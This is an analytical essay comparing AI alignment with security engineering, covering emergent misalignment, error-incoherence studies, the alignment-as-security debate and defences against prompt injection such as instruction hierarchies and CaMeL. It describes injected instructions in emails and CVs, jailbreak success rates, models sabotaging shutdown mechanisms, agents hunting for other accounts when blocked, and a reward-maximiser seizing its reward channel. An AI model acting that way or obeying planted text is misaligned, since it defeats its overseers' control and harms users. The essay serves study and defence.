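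These percentages are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers using different settings for the language model judging them, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular opinions about art and design, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Some of the effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind weakening a model's earlier safety training. The October figures are several times higher than these baselines, but they come from different models and scoring methods, so the baselines can't simply be subtracted from them.

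Even at 34.5%, about two in three answers were not misaligned. A model that had acquired a stable goal of harming people, and pursued it competently, would presumably act on it more consistently or hide it. The result from Betley and colleagues looks more like a change in the mixture of characters the model produces. For a company that uses the model, this is still a failure with no close counterpart in conventional software, because nobody asked for a malicious character and no line of code contains one.

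### Consistent and inconsistent failures

If failures came from a wrong goal, one would expect them to point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its attempts differ. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

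Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-usual attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but clearly less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

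Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface, as a simple model of a learned optimiser. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. They take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

The definition of incoherence carries much of the argument. Consider a programming task with a single test that a model passes with probability *p*. Its error is 1 − *p*, which divides into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The incoherence is then exactly *p*. A model that passes 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.1, and a much better one that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. On such a task, improvement alone makes a model look more incoherent. (It does not explain the finding about long tasks, since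 models generally do worse on those.)

RobertM makes a related criticism in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A highly capable system with tiny errors could score as very incoherent and still pursue its aims effectively, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that larger models became more consistent, or stayed the same, in most of the experiments, and that the small transformers trained to imitate a search failed because they lacked ability, which is not evidence about wrong goals. In a reply, a member of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

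*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result about reasoning length. For many questions, a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the extra inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models.

A system's incoherence is weak evidence of whether it has goals. A conventional program usually repeats the same bug whenever it gets the same input, so its incoherence is close to 0, though it has no goal. A system can also have high incoherence even if it sometimes pursues a goal skilfully. Suppose an agent works skilfully towards a harmful end in 1 run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the rest. Then 99% of its error is variance, even though the harmful run was purposeful.

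The benchmark tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not seriously wrong for them. They warn that when an objective is wrong, more capable models may come to fail mainly through bias. Their study gives good reason to expect erratic failures on long tasks, which a programmer used to reproducible bugs may find hard to diagnose. It provides little evidence about how often a model will learn an aim that nobody intended.

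### Four systems compared

A simple spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, and uses the counts to calculate the probability that a message is spam. This formula predicts the filter's behaviour better than the assumption that it wants to keep out spam. If spammers start misspelling words common in spam, a person who wanted to stop them would notice the trick, but the filter lets the messages through until someone updates its counts. Aligning the filter is a matter of what Jha and colleagues call task reliability.

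Having a goal is not enough to make a machine hard to align. Chess engines easily pass Dennett's test, and those that search through possible moves also meet Hubinger's definition of an optimiser. If a player blocks one line of attack, the engine finds another. But this goal causes no new alignment problem, because programmers specified it. The engine also searches only chess moves, so it does nothing to stop an opponent from unplugging it.

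A base model has no such steady aim. If it is given a question, it may answer or, as Goedecke notes, continue with a list of further questions. The intentional stance still works for the characters in its text. A reader and, in effect, the model can both predict that the murderer in a half-finished detective story will lie to the police. But that prediction applies only within the story, and the same model will write the detective just as readily. The computer comparison fits base models best, since almost everything they do depends on the text that someone puts in.

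Both descriptions apply to a tool-using agent. The surrounding program supplies the loop, memory and tools that Qiao and colleagues needed for a general-purpose computer. These also let the model act, observe the result and try something else. A conventional script that lacks permission to open a file stops with an error message unless a programmer has specified what it should do next. An agent with the same task may look for a copy of the file or for another account that has access. An observer can predict this by assuming that the agent is trying to finish the task, but not by reading only the code around the model.

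It is harder to tell where that persistence comes from. Gupta and colleagues list four possible sources of apparently goal-directed behaviour: an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a rule of thumb learned from rewards (such as "finish the task"), and a genuine internal goal. In one series of experiments, models sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, and the experimenters saw this as a sign of self-preservation. A later investigation attributed much of the sabotage to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task. The remedy depends on the source. A programmer can fix an unclear instruction by rewriting the prompt, as with any faulty specification, but a tendency that comes from training will still be there when the next user writes a different prompt.

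## Whether alignment has an adversary, as security does

Some alignment researchers think AI developers need the habits of mind of security engineers, who have long experience with systems that someone is trying to get into. An agent that finds a file locked and looks for another account with access behaves a little like a burglar who tries the windows when the door is locked. Others reply that this approach assumes an opponent who does not exist. Conventional computing includes both situations. A programmer who wants a till to add up correctly has no opponent, but one protecting it from thieves does, and the two use different methods.

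### The security mindset

The usual definition of the "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

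Several commenters on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another, Pat Cahalan, granted this but defended Schneier's distinction. He said engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as lightning striking a power line, while security professionals consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that natural failures are often far more common, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer.

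MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is finding the assumptions a system's security depends on and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them.

Passwords show the difference. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file may hide it in a protected part of the disk. Encrypting the file as well helps only a little, because the computer has to keep the key somewhere, and a thief who can read the disk can probably read the key too. Even seven keys in seven hiding places add little, since the trick that reveals the first two will probably reveal the rest. A security professional instead stores a one-way hash of each password, a number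 that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored number. A thief who reads the file still has nothing to type in, so the design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. (The professional would protect the file anyway, in case the hash turns out to have a flaw.)

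Yudkowsky gives an example from AI in the same dialogue. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that safety should not depend on anyone's guess about speed. A system that suspends itself after a fixed amount of improvement and waits for a programmer's approval is safe at any speed, provided the mechanism works, but if it relies on an operator to press a button, it is safe only when it improves more slowly than the operator can react. This is good advice whether or not there is an adversary, and it also addresses Wiener's worry about machines that act before anyone can intervene.

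### Random failures and failures that someone looks for

In the dialogue, a philanthropist asks why security has to be a separate subject, since programmers need to make computers do what they want anyway. The answer is that it matters whether a system's inputs are random or someone chooses them. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, and it receives a billion random inputs every second. It will not receive one of the bad inputs before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

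Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 randomly drawn inputs of the kind users send, and it fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, which would be good enough for many products.

The same formula shows why repeated tries help an attacker. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 tries is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a script can make those tries automatically.

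An attacker who can search for a failure needs far fewer tries than someone testing random inputs. Suppose an input has ten features, each present or absent, and the model fails on exactly one of the 1,024 combinations. Random inputs then fail just under 0.1% of the time. If an attacker can tell after each try whether the model came closer to failing, he can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the bad combination in at most 11 tries. With 40 features, a random input would fail about once in a trillion times, roughly a billion times less often, but the attacker would need at most 41 tries.

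His advantage comes from the hints. Without them he would have to try the combinations one by one. Designers often fail to notice that a system gives hints. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a machine that performs a dangerous action only on receiving a 20-character password. The builder has put it in a fortress and proved that it can never answer anything except "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess with the right first letter gets its "Nope" very slightly later. A password of lower-case letters has 26²⁰ possibilities, about 2 × 10²⁸, but someone who could time the answers exactly would need at most 520 guesses, 26 for each position. In practice the timing is noisy, so the attacker would repeat each guess many times. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the timing of the answers.

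Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, express the difference as two optimisation problems. Let θ stand for the design of a system and ℓ(θ, *x*) for the harm it does on input *x*. People who want to prevent accidents minimise the average harm over a fairly stable distribution D of situations:

min_θ E*ₓ* ∼ D ℓ(θ, *x*)

People who want to stop attackers minimise the harm from the worst input in the set A that an attacker can produce:

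min_θ max*ₓ* ∈ A ℓ(θ, *x*)

A fault that would occur by accident once in a million times adds almost nothing to a system's rate of accidental failure. It can still determine how often the system fails under attack, because an attacker who controls the conditions can trigger it every time. Attacks also change as attackers learn, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones.

Safety work also tends to protect the surroundings from the system, while security work tends to protect the system from malicious people, as Qi and colleagues put it. This difference explains a disagreement over jailbreaks. If a model gives bomb-making instructions that are too naive to work, critics say the jailbreak did no harm. A security researcher replies that the broken guardrail still matters because the next model's instructions may be better.

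The paper also warns against judging a measure only by whether it stops determined attackers. Alignment training and filters reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks get round them. An organisation that thinks only about such attackers may neglect cheap measures that would prevent many accidents.

A model that has learned the wrong aim fits neither problem neatly. No outsider is attacking it, but if it looks for ways to pursue that aim, the situations in which it fails are not a random sample.

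### Christiano's claim that the problems are the same

The strongest claim of a connection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2016 that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and vice versa. The claim is from his essay *Security and Alignment*, which is quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*. He gave two reasons. First, an AI system that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that remain stable when adversaries interfere with them. Second, if a serious failure might arise naturally in a very advanced system, an adversary will probably engineer it first.

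The second reason is plausible for many faults. Suppose a company's agent has a slight tendency to send out confidential files when that is the quickest way to finish a task. In normal use, that situation might arise once in several years. But an outsider who learns of the tendency can create the situation at any time, so the company's alignment problem will show up as a security incident.

Taken literally, though, the claim is false in both directions. If a thief copies customer records from a company's server, security has failed, even if the company's model was not involved and does exactly what everyone wants. Tampering with the model's code or rewards would fall under Christiano's first reason, but copying a file changes neither. One could stretch "alignment" to mean that everything goes as the owner wishes, but that definition would also include ordinary security measures such as burglar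 alarms.

Alignment can be difficult even without an attacker. If a couple share an assistant and disagree about how much of their money it should save, someone has to decide whose wishes it should follow. There may also be faults that outsiders cannot trigger. If a model misbehaved only on messages carrying its developer's valid digital signature, attackers could not forge the signature and would never discover the fault, but the developer's own staff might trigger it during ordinary work.

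The remaining prediction is that people with a motive to search for alignment faults will find many of them before they come to light by chance. Jailbreaks and prompt injection fit this prediction well. It does not require the model itself to be an adversary.

### An opponent that training might create

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky says that thinking about advanced AI is similar to thinking about security but not identical, because the AI itself is not an adversary if everything goes right. The two are similar because a system that searches very well for whatever scores highest may find an option its designers never considered, much as an attacker finds an input they overlooked.

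His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that always chooses the actions leading to the greatest reward. The reward is a number that arrives through a channel, and Hutter imagined that the programmers would control this channel and so teach the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the channel from the programmers. AIXI would then be doing what its definition specifies, without any attack or malfunction. To find the problem, Hay had to ask what else would satisfy the definition, as Schneier asked what else he could do with the card.

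Yudkowsky concludes from this that the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, with containment as a backup. He thinks developers cannot build a prison strong enough for a hostile superintelligence, and that if they somehow did, they would find it very hard to know that they had. He proposes the "Omni Test", in which designers consider whether the system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they have built the wrong system, even if it is too weak to do any harm yet. The reasoning is the same as for the hashed password. Giving the AI a harmless aim removes the need to assume that it is weak, which strengthening its containment would not do.

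Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 forum post, applies similar reasoning to machine learning. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had argued that in AI, as in other engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work. Pace replied that this is not enough when the thing being built may itself search for weaknesses. A slightly flawed bridge may fall down, but a slightly flawed AI could resemble a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits until it can collapse all at once.

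Pace illustrates the consequences with a prison whose inmates do maintenance work. The guards install a camera in office block 17, reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but inmates who were planning a tunnel now dig it in block 18. Similarly, developers who learn to understand part of a network's reasoning can train that part to be more useful without making the whole more secure, because harmful reasoning may persist in parts they do not understand.

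Pace objects to the common view that mistakes can be fixed after they appear, because it assumes that nobody exploits the flaw in the meantime. In a debate that Pace quotes, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said a designer would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms to an AI's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. But by the time a government notices an intruder in its computers, the intruder may have taken what he came for.

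The prison example shows what would follow if a model were an adversary, but it does not show that training produces one, because the inmates already want to escape when the story begins. Pace relies on an argument of Christiano's for that step. Training keeps whatever scores well. A model that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, since developers give more responsibility to models that perform well. Its score alone would therefore not distinguish it from a model that simply wanted to do the task. The CoinRun agent was a harmless case of the same ambiguity, because going for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in training. Christiano's argument is that training cannot rule out such a model. It does not establish how often training will produce one, and in the passage that Pace quotes, Christiano says he doesn't know.

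### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the comparison with security is misleading because training an AI to have good values usually involves no opponent. When a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. In Pope's view, gradient descent, the method that adjusts the AI's weights, does not adapt to defeat an alignment technique, so he regards a technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution.

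Pope accepts that deployed models have adversaries among their users. When he wrote, clever users could easily get ChatGPT to break its rules, although it followed them in the vast majority of ordinary conversations. But ChatGPT did not steer normal conversations towards inputs that would let it misbehave, and Pope thinks this is the property that matters. Some inputs, such as torture or starvation, would make humans act badly too, and nobody concludes that all humans have bad values. Decent people try to avoid those situations, and Pope expects that it will be much easier to build an AI that also avoids such inputs than one that no input can corrupt.

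Pope also lists ways neural networks differ from secure systems. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance, or double a model's size without changing anything else. Similar changes would usually ruin a cryptographic protocol. This is good evidence that networks tolerate arbitrary changes. But it is less relevant to the dispute than it looks because, as the arithmetic of random and deliberate failures shows, a system can withstand almost every arbitrary change and still fail on an input that someone has carefully chosen.

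His comparison with parents is more relevant. He imagines an absurd handbook on using the security mindset to guarantee that children have exactly the goals their parents intend. Parents manage without proofs, and most children do not become their parents' enemies. Critics can reply that children share their parents' biology and are roughly as capable as other people, so a failed upbringing rarely endangers everyone.

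Pope concedes that a bad enough alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI. But he argues that this does not make the earlier work adversarial, because an AI that does not exist yet cannot interfere with the research that might prevent it. He also notes that Yudkowsky shares his goal of not creating hostile systems, but expects it to be much harder to achieve.

In the discussion, one reader objected that in AI the intelligence is inside the system as well as among its users. The reader accepted that training itself is neutral, but held that most combinations of objective and training data lead to a misaligned AI, and that developers need a security mindset to find one of the few that don't. Pope answered that training processes do not think in response to what developers do. He thought the practical problem was to stop systems from gaming their specifications, and that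 large pretrained models had brought enormous progress on it because they already have some ability to generalise from limited instructions. Both accepted that security thinking is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists, but they disagreed about how few combinations of objective and training data avoid producing one.

### What evolution can tell us

An exchange in the comments on *AI safety mindset* shows where some of that disagreement comes from. A commenter separated the worry that people may optimise a system for some measure X and regret it when they get X, as with AIXI, from the worry that they may optimise for X and get a system that pursues something else, Y. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that a strong optimiser will find extreme ways to maximise X. But the commenter considered it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient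 descent may produce a malicious superintelligence, and said the article had not defended that assumption.

Yudkowsky replied that the second result is the usual one. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans pursue many other things and need technical training even to understand what they were selected for.

Pope rejects this use of evolution. He compares the human genome to an AI's training code, because it sets up how a brain learns, and the connections between a person's brain cells to the trained weights. Evolution changes the genome and has very little direct influence on what each brain learns. In his view, people in rich countries prefer ice cream to gazelle because each new brain is trained from scratch in surroundings that reward eating ice cream, not because an already trained system is behaving differently in a new setting. If he is right, evolution shows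 only the undisputed point that two systems trained on different data will differ.

Pope's correction weakens evolution as evidence of how a particular network will behave after training. It leaves open a broader comparison, in which evolution is an example of a process that selects for one result and produces agents with other aims. But a single example that worked very differently from gradient descent can hardly establish how often training will produce an adversary.

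### How rare the failures would have to be

In his comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah takes a position between Pope's and Pace's. Because security is so difficult, he would rather avoid creating powerful adversarial systems. Researchers might, for instance, align systems slightly more intelligent than people and then use them to help design their successors. Shah still thinks developers need very low failure rates, even before they face an adversary. If they rely on a detector to catch dangerous systems during training, a single random failure could produce an adversary that is hard to correct.

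The rate he has in mind is the share of whole systems that go wrong, not the share of bad answers used in the earlier calculation. Pope's 99% figure also applies to whole systems. If developers used a technique with a 99% success rate to train 100 systems, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This may be tolerable if people can detect and switch off any misaligned system, but not if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

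A low rate would also be very hard to demonstrate. A developer can test a model on 3,000 inputs but cannot train 3,000 leading models. Ten training runs with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Developers would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how training shapes a model's aims.

Testing has a further weakness that appears only if a failure has already occurred. The 0.1% bound assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as users' inputs. If a model could recognise tests and behaved well during them, 3,000 successes would be no evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Shah's detector has no such opponent until something goes wrong, which is why he wants to catch failures early.

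A commenter on the same page defends MIRI's view, saying that the people there think it is enormously difficult to avoid creating hostile AI, because a powerful search tends to find strange and extreme solutions even when no one is hostile. On this account, they do not assume that hostile AI is inevitable and then ask how to contain it. Shah answered that everyone involved was aiming to avoid powerful adversarial systems. He agreed that a design that stays safe under sudden jumps in ability would be preferable, other things being equal, but expected it to take much more time and effort. He also thought that capable systems would need to learn common sense, and would therefore understand that people don't want to die. He said his whole argument assumed that AI would improve gradually, and that he would be much less optimistic otherwise.

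### The premises and the recent evidence

Yudkowsky and Pace are right only if training fairly often produces systems with unintended aims, those systems can look for gaps in their safeguards, and people find out too late to correct them. Pope can accept that unintended aims sometimes arise, but his argument requires them to be rare, or mild and visible enough for developers to fix.

Little of the original argument rested on experiments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offers vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. That complaint is also fair to the dialogue and the prison story. It gives a reason to doubt the conclusion but doesn't show that it is false, and it also applies to Pope's comparison with parenting, which is another analogy.

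Experiments since 2025 partly support both sides. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad examples made models express malicious aims that nobody had requested, which supports the first assumption Yudkowsky and Pace rely on. But those models were easy to detect. Even with the least affected of the models trained on medicine, finance or sports, someone who asked ten questions outside its subject would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, if the answers were independent. The erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks also look more like accidents than like a search for weaknesses, although the training objectives in that study were not seriously wrong.

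Pope's account of adversarial users needs some revision, because defenders also adapt, as he said attackers do. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two best-protected models it tested in 2026. This result concerns people who attack models and does not settle whether a model would attack its own safeguards.

The experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism come closer to that question. Much of the sabotage may have had no hostile aim, but that is only partly reassuring to an engineer designing the mechanism. MIRI's dialogue argues that the search for a particular outcome breaks systems, whether or not an enemy is conducting it. An agent that treats each error message as a hint and tries another route has the same advantage over random failure as the attacker who needed only 11 tries. Pope may be right that training has no adversary, but an engineer who limits a persistent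 agent still has to consider inputs and routes that would almost never occur by chance.

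## Which security practices carry over to learned models

Engineers who need to limit a persistent agent can draw on about fifty years of work on controlling programs that aren't fully trusted. Much of this work applies to any program because it restricts what the program can access, regardless of how the program works internally. Other practices carry over only if learned models share certain features of ordinary code, such as a firm boundary between commands and data, or the ability to change one function without affecting the others.

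In *Security Mindset*, the pseudonymous security specialist elspood (2022) drew lessons for AI alignment from more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One lesson is that a system will have any failure its designers did not deliberately guard against. elspood therefore asked programmers to write three "abuser stories" for each new feature, for instance about a customer who tries to pay minus $100 and get a refund. This habit does not depend on the technology, so a team building an agent can adopt it unchanged. But elspood also thinks software security is "probably several magnitudes of difficulty easier" than alignment, and that programmers have not yet managed even to secure software.

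### Limiting what a program can reach

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles that engineers still teach. Least privilege gives each program and user only the access that the task requires. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access against a record of who may do what. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation "failed to thrive" even in ordinary software.

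Engineers can apply least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access it needs, to a model without understanding its weights. A photo viewer that can open only the pictures folder cannot leak its owner's tax return, even if it has a bug or a thief wrote it or took it over. This protection works as long as the viewer can reach files only through the operating system's checks. An agent can meet the same condition because the program around the model can refuse any command the model produces.

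Limiting permissions is also more important for agents. An ordinary program with too many permissions seldom uses the extra ones, because its code contains no instructions to use them. An agent that meets an obstacle may find and use them while looking for a way around it.

However, applying least privilege requires someone to know in advance what access the task needs. This is easy for a photo viewer but hard for an assistant asked to help with next week's travel. The assistant may need the calendar, the mailbox, a web browser and a payment card, and once it has all of these, there is little access left to restrict. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. That is difficult when the assistant has to release some data to do its job.

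The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta" for AI agents. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without external communication, the data cannot leave. Keeping out untrusted content stops outsiders from planting instructions, but it would not stop a model from leaking a file on its own initiative. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper of the same name by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper describes its designs as constraining agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This makes the agents much less useful as general-purpose assistants, which people want precisely for tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

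Access rules also need actions with a fixed meaning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tool for sending email, whose purpose is clear from its name, with a mouse click at given coordinates, which may log the user in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. A company can write a sensible rule about who may receive email, but not about clicks at a particular spot.

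### Commands hidden in data

An access check can also succeed for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not indicate whose authority it was using.

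Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. If users must give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

SQL injection is a related flaw. SQL is the usual language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a clinic's website asks for a surname and pastes it, between quotation marks, into a command to find appointments under that name. A visitor can type a closing quotation mark followed by a condition that is true of every record. The database then treats the visitor's text as part of the command and returns everyone's appointments. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure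 before filling the gap. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname, even if the text contains a quotation mark or an apostrophe, as O'Brien does.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because in both, a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He has noticed that many security professionals assume the two flaws are alike. In his example, a recruiter tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. A parameterised query can keep commands and values apart because a database handles them differently, but a language model just predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C thinks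 it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection.

A processor stores instructions and data as numbers in the same memory, yet engineers have added ways to separate them, including a memory-tagging feature in ARM chips that David C mentions. Receiving both in the same form therefore does not by itself prevent a model from separating them. The greater difficulty is that people often want the data to affect what a model does. A surname never needs to act as a database command, but a user may ask an assistant to deal with the requests in an email. The model then has to judge which requests the user would want it to carry out, and parameterised queries provide no way to make that judgement.

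David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He says developers should assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, and should rely mainly on fixed safeguards outside the model. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's payment system. That is sensible if the agent's job is to summarise email, but if its job is to pay invoices that arrive by email, the rule would block legitimate payments as well as attacks.

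### Privileges taught by training

Developers can also train a model to give some instructions priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI based this approach on operating systems, which reserve the most powerful operations for a privileged "kernel mode". They wrote that language models behaved as if every instruction ran in kernel mode, so they trained models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

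Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, use four levels. In descending order these are the system message, the developer who builds an application, the user, and text returned by tools. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

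If the system message requires French and the user wants fewer than 50 words, the model should answer in French in fewer than 50 words. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer in German, no response can follow all three instructions, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

A planted instruction to "also send a copy to this address" does not contradict a user's request for a summary, so a model that applied the rule literally would follow both unless a higher level had forbidden such copies. To avoid this, the model has to recognise that the user would object, which again requires judgement about what people mean.

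Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program could grade. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini fail, tried them on its latest version and revised them. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers then offered bounties to 127 human attackers, who could refine their attacks as they went. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. When a second copy of the model also checked the answers, the figure fell to 7.1%.

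This is a large improvement, but a file permission that failed in more than one case in ten would be useless. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that blocking 99% of attacks is not good enough in application security. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a five-level hierarchy to a security lattice, a classical scheme in which a lower level may not write to a higher one. An operating system can enforce that rule on every write, whereas training only makes a violation less likely.

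Training a model to resist injections does not always work in new situations either. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, on tasks that change as the agent works. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, an older and more predictable benchmark. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes the boundary as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models.

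The newest models resist standard attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 949 injected tasks run on each of five models without any outside protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, since the attacks did not adapt to it, and adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tried in large tests.

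### Privileges enforced outside the model

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does not require the model to resist prompt injections. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) calls it an apparent advance because it treats language models as untrusted parts within a secure framework. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate one reads.

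Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In Willison's account, CaMeL handles the request roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, gets an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model cannot see it.
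3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, which may allow known recipients and require the user's approval for others.

If the email says to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which was a weakness in Willison's original design. The policy and CaMeL's record of where each value came from are meant to catch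 this.

David C found that the model does not separate instructions from data internally. CaMeL adds that separation in the software around the model, much as a parameterised query separates a command from its values. In CaMeL, the program is the command and the email is the value.

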